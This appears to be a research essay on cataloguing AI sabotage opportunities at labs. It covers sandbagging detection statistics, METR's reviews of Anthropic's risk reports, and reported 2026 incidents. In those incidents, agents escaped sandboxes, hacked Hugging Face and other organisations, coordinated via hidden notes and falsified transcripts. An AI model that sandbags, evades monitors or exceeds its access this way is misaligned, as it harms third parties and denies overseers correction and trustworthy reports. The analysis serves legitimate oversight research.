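Research code contains many honest errors. People write it quickly and may run it only a few times. They don't know the right answer in advance, so a wrong one may not look wrong. Suppose an agent at Tarn tests a new safety technique with a badly chosen setting, and the team drops the technique because it appears useless. The code looks the same whether the agent was careless or wanted the team to drop the technique.

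Anthropic's staff already see this kind of error. The company's list of common mistakes by Mythos Preview includes simple ones that make a safety measure look less promising than it is, a result a saboteur might want. In the audit experiment, Treutlein and colleagues also had a model search for subtle flaws that could indicate sabotage, and it found some in the benign models' work too. The benign models' work passed only when the model looked for unmistakable signs, such as destructive actions that no error could explain.

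Bad behaviour in tests can also have innocent-seeming motives. For *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind put its Gemini models into 17 simulated workplaces that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs, often because they played a role too enthusiastically or pursued a goal too hard. One of Anthropic's outside partners gave models an AI research project that already contained small acts of sabotage. An early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue them. The setting was artificial, but agents do take over each other's unfinished work, so one agent could continue sabotage that another started.

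### Searching research code for planted flaws

Reviewers have not done well at detecting sabotage in experiments. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes a test with nine machine-learning research projects and sabotaged variants of them. The best reviewer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, achieved an AUROC of 0.77, which means it would rate a random sabotaged project as more suspicious than a random honest one 77 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Its first suggested repair fixed the planted flaw in 42 per cent of sabotaged projects, and at least one of its top five did so in 53 per cent.

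People with AI assistance performed slightly worse. They received an AI model's audit and had 15 minutes to read about each project and an hour and 45 minutes to examine the code. With more time, they might have found more. Newer models are probably better auditors than those tested, but they may be better saboteurs too. Redwood Research found that models could already create sabotage that partly evaded monitors of the same ability.

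An AUROC of 0.77 is even less useful when sabotage is rare. An auditor with that score might flag 70 per cent of sabotaged projects and 30 per cent of honest ones. If 10 of Tarn's 1,000 projects contained sabotage, the auditor would flag 7 of them along with 297 honest ones. Tarn would have to investigate about 43 projects for each sabotaged one it caught.

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 25 people with varying experience of machine learning and AI safety examined whole research transcripts. They struggled to catch sabotage even with AI assistance and five guesses at what the saboteur had done. The study defined sabotage as a deliberate action that makes an experiment's main result wrong, which excluded the choice of research question and small errors that left the main conclusion unchanged. This definition is sensible for an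 experiment because it gives each transcript a right answer, but it leaves out much of diffuse sandbagging, such as spending months on an unpromising idea and reporting the disappointing results accurately.

### How many bad acts it takes

A single false result rarely derails a research programme. Anthropic tries not to rely too heavily on one experiment or line of research, and it checks findings in more ways as it depends on them more. If an agent at Tarn reverses the result of one experiment, the next few may contradict it, and somebody will look for the reason. A saboteur therefore has to either find the few experiments that matter most and tamper with them convincingly, which takes skill, or make much of the work slightly worse.

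Anthropic makes a statistical argument that few models could commit sabotage exactly once. Suppose separate copies of a model meet n good opportunities, and each copy independently attacks with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is highest at p = 1/n, where it is about 37 per cent for large n. Even at that rate, there is about a 63 per cent chance of either no attack or at least two, and a second attack would give monitors another chance to detect the sabotage.

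The argument is weaker than it looks, because the 63 per cent includes a 37 per cent chance of no attack at all. The chance of two or more attacks is only about 26 per cent. If an attack happens at this rate, there is about a 58 per cent chance that it will be the only one. Monitors would probably get a second chance only if the model attacked more often than the ideal rate. Anthropic argues that a model would be unlikely to hit that rate precisely, but if the model attacked less often, any attack it made would be even more likely to be the only one.

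Diffuse sabotage gives reviewers many chances, but they may not be able to tell it from ordinary error. Suppose Tarn's reviewers flag 1.5 per cent of honest tasks as faulty, and 2 per cent of tasks by an agent that sometimes sabotages its work. The number of tasks that Tarn needs in each group to see the difference is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.015 and p₂ is 0.02. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real one. The answer is about 10,800 tasks in each group. Reviewers would expect to flag 162 of the honest tasks and 216 of the others.

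The table assumes that the agent completes 120 safety research tasks a day and that Tarn collects the honest group at the same time.

| Share of the saboteur's tasks that reviewers flag | Tasks needed in each group | Time at Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 10,800 | 90 days |
| 3% | about 1,530 | 13 days |
| 5% | about 400 | just over 3 days |

A small rise in flagged tasks can also reflect a larger amount of sabotage. If reviewers catch only one planted flaw in ten, the half-percentage-point rise means that about 5 per cent of the agent's tasks contain a planted flaw.

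In practice, Tarn would also need to know that the comparison group was honest and that its tasks were equally hard. It could compare the agent's safety work with its other research, but slightly harder problems could easily account for a difference of half a percentage point. For reasons like this, Anthropic said in February that it was not confident it could detect sandbagging by looking for unusually poor results in particular research areas.

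### How Anthropic rates the two research pathways

Anthropic rated these protections against diffuse sandbagging and targeted sabotage of its safety research:

| Pathway | Mitigating factor | February 2026, Opus 4.6 | April 2026, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | The model is unlikely to do it | Strong | Moderate |
| Diffuse | People take part in the research or check it | Weak | Moderate |
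| Diffuse | Monitoring | Weak | Weak |
| Diffuse | Training rewards good work on similar tasks | Weak | Weak |
| Targeted | The model is unlikely to do it | Moderate | Moderate |
| Targeted | Monitoring | Moderate | Moderate |
| Targeted | People check the research | Not listed | Weak |

Human involvement became a better protection against diffuse sandbagging even as the model gained independence, perhaps because Anthropic's argument changed. In February, Anthropic said that people frequently took part in all critical research. In its April report, it argued instead that staff did not trust the model enough to accept important work without review. This protection depends on the model continuing to make mistakes, and the company expects it to weaken as models become more reliable. It may already be weakening, since thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of substituting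 for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

Anthropic doubts that sandbagging would lead it to fundamentally wrong conclusions about a project, provided that the project is at least one employee's main priority. Side projects may get much less attention, but they could still matter later.

Anthropic mainly argues that frequent, severe sandbagging would be obvious to researchers who watch the quality of Claude's work closely, and that rare, mild sandbagging might go unnoticed but would do little damage. It also points out that scores on its safety-related tests improve from model to model much as its other scores do, which is some evidence that models are not holding back specifically on safety work. The main argument is convincing for the extremes, but at Tarn, an agent could put flaws in one task in 20 for three months before anyone could tell from the numbers.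 Whether that would do serious harm depends on which tasks it chose.

In September, Anthropic kept its overall rating for misalignment at "low". That rating does not show whether either research pathway has become more dangerous.

### What a catalogue can record

A catalogue of places is most useful when an agent can cause the harm in only a few of them. Tarn can prevent agents from falsifying an evaluation score by securing every program and file that affects it. Diffuse sandbagging is harder to prevent this way, because Tarn's agents complete about 3,600 safety research tasks a month and could do slightly worse work on nearly all of them. If people carefully repeated 50 of those tasks, an agent could still sandbag on the other 3,550. A list of all 3,600 would be accurate but would not help anyone decide what to fix.

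Tarn would do better with one entry for diffuse sandbagging that describes how the company would notice it. The entry could record what share of the work people review, how often they flag a fault, which honest work they compare it with, and how long it would take to detect a given rise in faults. To estimate how much reviewers miss, Tarn could plant harmless flaws and count how many the reviewers find.

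Tarn's entry should still list the projects that are nobody's main priority, and the decisions that depend on one agent's choice of hypothesis or interpretation of a result, since Anthropic expects its monitoring to be less effective at those stages. An outsider could suggest nearly all of these headings without knowing anything about Tarn's code. To fill them in, Tarn would have to measure its reviewers' performance, and if it had never done so, even an insider would have no results to look up.

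## What outsiders can work out from public information

The best reason to think that outsiders can guess a company's list of sabotage opportunities well is that AI developers have little freedom in how they train a large model. Every developer needs thousands of chips, the chips break, and a person or a program has to restart the job at any hour. Someone who understands these constraints can work out much of what a company's infrastructure must contain without seeing it. Developers have also published a lot about how they deal with them.

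### What a training run gives away

Meta gave an unusually full account of a training run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In one 54-day period, the job stopped 466 times, or more than eight times a day. Meta planned 47 of these stops, for instance to upgrade firmware or change the settings or dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78 per cent of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, which *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes to automated recovery.

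An outsider can infer from this that any developer working at that scale very probably has a program that can load a copy of the weights and restart an enormous job without human approval. It is harder to guess how often the program does this. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives figures for two older models, BLOOM and OPT-175B, and *TrainMover* (2024) cites one for Meta's smaller jobs. The last column below scales each rate to a job on all 20,000 chips at Tarn Labs, the invented company, assuming that stops increase in proportion to the number of chips.

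| Training run | Chips | Reported stops or failures | Same rate at Tarn, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 chip failures a week | 7 to 15 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | More than 40 in two weeks | At least 58 |
| Meta's jobs on 1,024 chips | 1,024 | One every 7.9 hours | 59 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | 10 or 11 |

The estimates differ by a factor of eight, partly because the sources count different things. But even at seven stops a day, Tarn would want a recovery program, so the outsider can be fairly confident that Tarn has one and can write much of the program's catalogue entry. The invariant is that every restart uses the approved code and data, and a *checkpoint* (a saved snapshot of the partly trained model) from the same run. The recovery program, its settings and the checkpoint store could each break this invariant. Tarn could detect a breach by recording a digital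 fingerprint of the files before each stop and comparing it with one taken afterwards.

Meta's passing mention of dataset changes is also useful. If operators change the dataset partway through a run, the company will have several approved copies to check the data against, and if it checked only the first, it would miss anything added later.

Smaller developers sometimes reveal more. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 480 chips that had hardware problems almost every week. The developer kept four spare eight-chip machines outside the normal pool, so 32 chips were idle on purpose. A company with a similar reserve should include it in its compute accounting. The developer also saved 360 checkpoints, each containing a set of weights. The last few checkpoints of a run may be nearly as valuable as the finished model, so an outsider should ask whether a company protects them equally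 well.

Fault reports also help outsiders judge how easily a company would notice sabotage. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites ByteRobust, a system that ByteDance used on 9,600 chips. In three months it detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones, which it found by watching for sudden jumps in measures of how well training was going. Engineers dealing with about 65 implicit failures a day would need a good reason to suspect that one of them was deliberate.

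### Tools, disclosures and former staff

Many developers build on the same public tools. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training language models with Nvidia's NeMo framework on a cluster that ran Slurm, an open-source job scheduler. Anyone can learn from Slurm's manual what ordinary users and administrators are each allowed to do. They can't learn from it which people or agents at Tarn are administrators, or whether Tarn has replaced Slurm with its own scheduler. The Salamandra team also had to requeue each interrupted job by hand, so the inference about recovery programs may not hold for smaller developers.

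Outsiders can also break the published pathways into smaller parts. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists what a rogue person or model could corrupt to influence later models, including synthetic training data, reinforcement learning environments, alignment data, training code, and the AI evaluators that score models. Each is a place to look for sabotage opportunities, and outsiders can identify it with only a general knowledge of how companies train models. The paper also covers employees and contractors who misuse their access, whom Greenblatt and Anthropic mostly left out.

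Companies' own disclosures are more specific. Anthropic's risk reports name particular controls on its weights and state a minimum for how much its monitors examine. Accounts of failures can be even more informative. Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor's Test Just Broke Containment* (2026) describes OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that models had escaped from a test environment through a flaw in an internal service that handled software downloads. An outsider could reasonably have listed such a service beforehand, because machines without internet access still need software from somewhere. Even OpenAI had not known about the flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mentions that the company also discussed the compromise of its infrastructure in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference.

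Outsiders occasionally get to see a company's real settings. After the attack on Hugging Face, the security company HiddenLayer reported that publicly accessible repositories contained some of Hugging Face's production configuration, which was never meant to leave its cluster. Outsiders can't count on such accidents, and a company will presumably change the exposed settings as soon as it finds out.

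Journalists and former employees can explain how people work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that researchers who run evaluations often use "helpful-only" models, which lack the guardrails of the public versions. A malicious employee might misuse one. This suggests another entry for Tarn, with the invariant that only named people can start a helpful-only model and that somebody monitors each one. The article also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI. People like him know which rules staff tend to follow and which they find a nuisance, but their knowledge of particular systems becomes outdated after they leave.

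From these sources, an outsider could name a recovery program, a checkpoint store, a set of spare machines, a download service and a group of helpful-only models at Tarn, and would probably be right about most of them. This list is far more specific than "poisoned training data", but it does not identify a sabotage opportunity because the outsider does not know who can do what to any of the items.

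### Two and a half months of foresight

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Shlegeris, 2026) tries to estimate how much information outsiders lack. Shlegeris compares joining a leading AI company and seeing its private information with staying outside and having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know *n* months later. He asks how large *n* would have to be for the two to be equally helpful for making AI go well. His median guess is 2.5 months, which is similar to the median view of the company staff he has asked.

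He thinks the most important private information concerns safety work. Employees know much more than outsiders about how companies train a model's character, what alignment problems come up and how staff deal with them. They can also judge how colleagues would react to evidence of misalignment, which is hard to assess from outside even though it isn't exactly secret. Some employees told him that what they learned inside had moderately changed their views on the risk, and others said it made little difference.

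He thinks early knowledge of what models can do matters less. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, but competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. He considers algorithms the least important area, because models with public weights already reveal much of how training works, and most of what researchers know about misalignment does not depend on such details.

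Employees don't know everything either, because companies keep some information within particular teams and a competitor may hold the most interesting secret. Shlegeris guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive.

He is "not very sure" about the figure and would like somebody to do a proper survey. The figure also applies to him personally, and he talks to company researchers all the time and hears the rumours. Someone without those contacts would presumably find it much harder to work out the same things.

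Shlegeris expects the gap between what insiders and outsiders know to shrink soon, then perhaps to become much larger. If AI sped up one company's research and the company pulled well ahead, it would have less reason to release its best models, and gossip might dry up. Faster progress would also make being two months behind worse than it is now. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 may be an early example, although the company did describe it in a public risk report. Laws could help keep outsiders informed. Shlegeris mentions California's SB 53, which requires companies to report to the state every three months on the risks from models they use internally.

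The estimate is encouraging about pathways but has very little bearing on opportunities, because none of the three areas he considers includes permissions or settings. His unit of measurement also suits some kinds of information better than others. A crystal ball that shows what outsiders will know in 2.5 months is a good substitute for early access to a model the company is about to release. It would not reveal who can write to a folder at Tarn, since outsiders will probably never know that.

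### Simulated companies as written guesses

Researchers who build a simulated company must decide which systems it has, who uses them and what each account can do. The simulation is therefore a guess about how real companies are set up, and other people can inspect it. Most of these simulations exist to test AI agents at office work or to test monitoring, and their builders may not have meant them as guesses about sabotage.

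*AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a generator that uses a language model to expand a short specification of a business, its workforce and its systems into a detailed profile. The simulated employees have mail, chat, calendars and files. The simulation also includes mock versions of Weights & Biases, which records the results of machine-learning experiments, and Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. In one example, an agent has to choose between training runs. Run B has the lowest *loss*, a measure of error, but it used more data than the others, so the fair comparison favours Run A. A saboteur at a real company could do harm by recommending Run B, and a reviewer might take it for an honest mistake. In the simulation, the right answer follows from the records and rules the generator created.

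*WorkWorlds* (2026) criticises earlier simulated companies for containing only the systems and data that their tasks need, without a history of operations or the differing views of employees. One of them, EnterpriseBench, restricts what each role can see but has no dates or versions. The missing history matters for a sabotage catalogue because many opportunities are left over from earlier projects, like the old setting on the shared folder.

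Simulations built to study insider threats contain both a simulated company and the threats to it. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) covers 51 simulated days and 2,904 records of activity, of which 96.4 per cent are noise. A language model that invents a company's records can contradict itself, so a conventional program keeps track of what happened and the language model only writes the text. The benchmark's four scenarios are meant to go undetected by anyone who looks at only one kind of record or one day at a time. This makes them a sensible choice for testing a detector, but it isn't evidence that a real company faces the same four threats.

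MOLE, from Carnegie Mellon University, is larger, with 150 AI-operated accounts using nine services over 30 simulated workdays. It contains 12 threats. Someone at an AI developer could check, for each threat, whether any account at the company has the access it requires. How much the simulation reveals about a real developer depends on how its builders chose the 12 threats and on whether anyone who knows such a company's systems has checked them. Without that check, a monitor that caught all 12 would show only that it can catch the threats its testers thought of.

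In *Simulated Control Evaluations*, Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) came close to measuring how much less accurate a generic guess is than one based on the actual systems. They tried to predict how well five monitors would protect a particular set of software systems, measured by the chance of catching an attack before one succeeded unnoticed, with the monitors set to flag 5 per cent of honest work. Predictions from tests in a separate, general-purpose environment were typically wrong by 10.1 percentage points. The error fell to 3.6 points when a language model simulated the systems themselves, with access to their code and to records of honest work on them.

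An outsider can build the general-purpose environment, but normally only the company has the code and records for the other one. The measure of protection also varied between kinds of sabotage, with a standard deviation of about 20 points, so an outsider who got the average exactly right could still miss the weakest places. The experiment used another test environment in place of a real company's systems, and an outsider who had studied one developer carefully might do better than a generic test. But the result suggests that a company's own code and records help a good deal, even for people who already know the general kinds of attack.

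### What stays out of view

Suppose an outsider has correctly guessed that Tarn has a recovery program. The program might only have permission to restart one job, or it might have full control of the cluster because an engineer set it up in a hurry and never went back to narrow its permissions. The first version may need only a routine check, while the second could be among the worst entries in the catalogue. The outsider can't tell which one Tarn has, because any published account of its training would fit either.

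Exceptions to published rules cause a similar problem. Tarn may announce that two people must approve any access to the weights, even though the engineers on call at night and one automatic account that predates the rule are exempt. These exemptions create the opportunity for sabotage, but outsiders can't see them from the announcement. A company may have good reasons for keeping its exceptions out of a public report.

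Half-finished migrations are probably even harder to guess. Suppose Tarn is moving its jobs to a new scheduler that rejects any job without a named owner. For three months the old scheduler keeps running for the teams that have not moved, and it accepts jobs from anyone. Tarn's engineers write an accurate post about the new scheduler, and an outsider who reads it wrongly concludes that every job has an owner.

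Ownership is often unclear even inside the company. The script that copies evaluation results into the committee's report may have belonged to someone who left in the spring. An outsider can ask who owns it, but it may have no owner, and nobody at Tarn will find that out until someone tries to fill in the owner field.

These facts also change quickly. *TrainMover* lists bug fixes, urgent security patches, and firmware and driver updates as frequent causes of interruptions, and says that operators regularly move work around the cluster. Meta's automated maintenance alone stopped the Llama 3 job at least once a day. Suppose an outsider obtained a perfect list of Tarn's opportunities, and 3 per cent of the entries changed each week. After 11 weeks, which is about Shlegeris's 2.5 months, 28 per cent of the original entries would have changed. After six months, more than half would have. The list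 would also lack any opportunities that had appeared since.

Insiders' documents can also be wrong. A miscommunication left misconfigured test environments open, which let Claude models onto the internet. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by thezvi, puts the number of times this happened at 141,006. An outsider who had obtained the test design would have listed the environments as sealed, and so would the people running them. The insiders had not checked what the environments were actually connected to, which was necessary to find the mistake and which outsiders have no way to do.

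## What inside access and real incidents have added

Most outsiders can't check what a company's systems are connected to, but Anthropic has let a few people look more closely. METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage reports with access to unpublished material, and one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal defences. In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into real organisations during tests. Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, then published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong.

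### METR's first review

METR started its official review of Anthropic's pilot report in August 2025, about ten weeks before publication. Its staff read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of the company's capability thresholds. They could question Anthropic's staff on Slack and ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

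METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that training had not penalised the model for mentioning deception in its reasoning text. The answers are confidential. METR wanted to compare them with what employees believed, but by the time it published, it had interviewed only one and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the overall risk was very low and that each of the nine pathways contributed little to it. It agreed only "mostly" with two of the claims behind that conclusion: that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it probably had no stable dangerous goals. The reviewers thought a model might learn to act on a bad goal without writing about it, and might also recognise tests without writing that down, which would make good behaviour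 in tests less reassuring.

Anyone could have raised these doubts, but unpublished information made them more serious. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider could not have known the right answer, and it seems nobody at Anthropic had checked carefully until METR asked.

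METR also had doubts about the step from pathways to opportunities. Anthropic had estimated how complex a model's actions would have to be to sabotage safety research or poison training data, but had not explained how it made the estimates. METR pointed out that the steps required probably depend heavily on the company's precautions, and that without any, existing models might conceivably succeed. METR had documents, written answers and conversations to go on, but it doesn't mention having direct access to Anthropic's code or settings. Reviewers without that access can't inspect the systems to check how hard an attack would be.

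One of METR's suggestions required no inside information. Anthropic had concentrated on models that carry out safety research badly, and METR thought the company should pay more attention to models that steer a team towards the wrong research.

### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, wrote the internal review of the pilot report. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, their team checked the report's facts and had access to all the information its writers had. As Anthropic employees, they were less independent than METR.

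Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that both review teams, who had seen evidence not included in the report, agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but questioned some of its arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern, and thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements.

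Anthropic's staff also write that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to "substantially revise" their threat models, so even insiders needed several rounds of criticism to arrive at the nine published pathways.

Anthropic tried a different kind of internal reviewer for its August 2026 risk report. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and published the model's review, as The Next Web describes. A model can search far more material than two people can. But Mythos 5 was one of the report's two main subjects, so its review is weak evidence about the model's safety.

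### METR's second review

METR received the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and asked more than two dozen questions about it. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version too. METR (2026) recommends its first review to readers because that review covers the original report.

The second, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its alignment assessment. METR expected the model to recognise artificial tests. The model had also cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs on a set of METR's own long programming tasks, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5, though the comparison was not rigorous. METR suspected that the assessment had missed other misbehaviour.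 It therefore mostly, but not fully, agreed that the pathways of diffuse sandbagging, poisoned training data and influence on governments contributed little risk.

METR also criticised the survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after a follow-up that METR thought might have pressured them. The original answers were in the model's public system card, so anyone could have made this criticism by comparing two published documents.

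The information Anthropic gave METR privately was often reassuring. For instance, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training environments rewarded models for seeking power. METR learned that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the environments, but that people had done a basic check of those, which removed much of METR's concern.

Other private answers had mixed or worrying implications. Anthropic disclosed that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at hiding a side task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes. METR also learned details of how training had changed since Opus 4.5, which convinced it that the older model's behaviour was not strong evidence about the newer one. An outsider would have had no way to learn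 how large those changes were.

METR says the five redacted passages did not have a large influence on its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but the only change it required was to the wording of one minor issue.

In its first review, METR had also observed that Claude could probably look for weaknesses in far more places than any single employee could. It recommended that Anthropic analyse how its staff use AI and "what opportunities [the AI systems] might have for sabotage". Such an analysis would be close to the insiders' half of a catalogue, and the recommendation suggests that Anthropic had probably not already shown METR a thorough one.

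### Three weeks inside Anthropic

David Rein of METR came closer to checking actual opportunities. In early 2026 he spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with substantial access to the systems and to staff who could answer questions. METR (2026) reports that he found several previously unknown weaknesses, many easy to guess and many "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic has since fixed some, and METR did not think any severely undermined the main claims of the Opus 4.6 report.

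This is the most direct published evidence on whether outsiders could guess a company's list. It suggests that they could guess a useful part of it but would miss a lot, though it doesn't show how large either part is. A weakness can also seem easy to guess once somebody has found it. To measure the overlap between outsiders' guesses and the list, METR would have needed people without access to write down their guesses before Rein began, which capture-recapture also requires.

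Rein also tested whether models could tell good ideas for attacking Anthropic's safeguards from bad ones. The best model scored 59 per cent, while a human specialist scored about 90 per cent on 12 of the questions. The test had only 32 ideas, half of them good. If the model got 19 of the 32 right, random guessing would do at least as well almost one time in five. The specialist got about 11 out of 12, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 62 per cent to nearly 100.

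The high score also came from only one specialist, and a person had decided which ideas were good, so it may partly reflect two researchers thinking alike. Even if the score is accurate, recognising a good idea is easier than coming up with one, so an outsider who could judge 90 per cent of ideas correctly might still think of far fewer than 90 per cent of a company's weak points. The models' low score dates from March 2026 and may not apply to newer models.

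### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 provide a different kind of check because nobody chose the weak points in advance. The largest began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI gave to agents without its usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were supposed to have no internet access but could use an internal service that supplied software packages. Many jobs shared one credential for this service by design.

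In May, during earlier training runs, agents began leaving notes for one another on the service, which they could do without hacking it. In July, agents in the ExploitGym tests used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

There had been several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and saw instances of unauthorised internet access.
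- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test that was using the service improperly. They advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed two days later.

The attack on Hugging Face started on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The trace existed and people read it, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise what it meant. A catalogue entry should therefore also name somebody who can stop a test based on a trace.

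Three outside investigators, two from METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the shared notes and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. The investigation's terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach, so METR's findings are mainly about what the agents did and why.

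The accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for the solutions online, and Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted answers to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes were among those 198.

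The agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The agents had assumed that a company's system works as a public document describes, a mistake an outsider can easily make.

Some agents tried to hide what they had done from the scoring program, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that finally reach its graders and monitors. METR and OpenAI may be describing different runs, but a catalogue should not rely on an agent's transcript as the only record of what the agent did.

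### Anthropic's open test environments

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, and neither company knew this was false. Irregular's chief executive had co-written RAND's list of ways to steal model weights, so a lack of security expertise is an unlikely explanation.

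Claude's task was to break into fictional systems, and for most of each run it treated the real ones as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but convinced itself it was in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded its target was real. Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That description seems right for how Claude got onto the internet, but less so for Opus 4.7's decision to continue.

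Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the break-in. Anthropic's routine monitoring was also unlikely to find it. According to rud.is, Anthropic sampled only 0.2 per cent of activity in the part of its AI use where all of these incidents happened. If each run had a 0.2 per cent chance of review, the chance that at least one of the six runs would be reviewed was about 1.2 per cent.

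Anthropic's first search also missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that the company found the batch in August while compiling material for METR, and that it contained a fourth incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January, a few weeks before METR began reviewing the sabotage report on that model. In March, METR wrote that its confidence in its conclusion rested partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That was accurate, because the January incident happened during a test, but METR didn't know about the incident, which was highly relevant to its review.

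This was the second time METR's involvement had led Anthropic to discover a problem of its own, after the question about training pressure in 2025. Both times, METR asked for information without knowing where the problem was, and Anthropic found it while preparing the answer.

Misconfiguration does not explain every incident. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online, as Anthropic acknowledged in August. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

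A later review of Anthropic's internal tests found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The review found no cases of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach unauthorised outside systems.

### Whether anyone had listed these weaknesses

The table compares five of the events with Greenblatt's and Anthropic's lists of pathways. The last event involved the unlogged agent on Anthropic's sensitive cluster.

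| Event | On a published list? | Immediate cause | What an outsider could have named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | On Greenblatt's, in last place; not on Anthropic's | Unknown flaws in software from another company | The package service, but not its flaws |
| OpenAI's agents coordinated through shared notes | No separate entry on either | A shared credential, which was a design choice | Shared credentials in general, but not this one |
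| OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over part of its research systems | On Greenblatt's, as a security failure; partly on Anthropic's, under rogue deployment | Several flaws, including one already public, and material left over from earlier break-ins | The danger, but not the route |
| Claude broke into three organisations | On Greenblatt's, in last place; not on Anthropic's | A configuration error | The need to test what the machines could reach, but not the result |
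| Anthropic's agent started others without permission checks | Partly on both, as a form of rogue deployment | Old instructions that nobody had removed | The danger, but not the instructions |

Outsiders could have named the general danger in nearly every row. In most rows, they could also have asked a question that would have exposed the problem if someone had tested the system to answer it. But they could not have written the specific entry, and insiders had not written it either.

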